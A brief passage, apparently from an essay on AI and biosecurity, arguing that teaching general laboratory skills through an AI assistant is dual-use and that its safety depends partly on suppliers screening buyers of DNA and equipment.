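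General training in laboratory skills is harder to classify, because the same lessons help both vaccine researchers and attackers. It looks tolerable where suppliers reliably check who is buying DNA and equipment, and much less so where they don't. The safety of teaching these skills through an AI assistant therefore depends partly on checks that its developer can't put in place alone.
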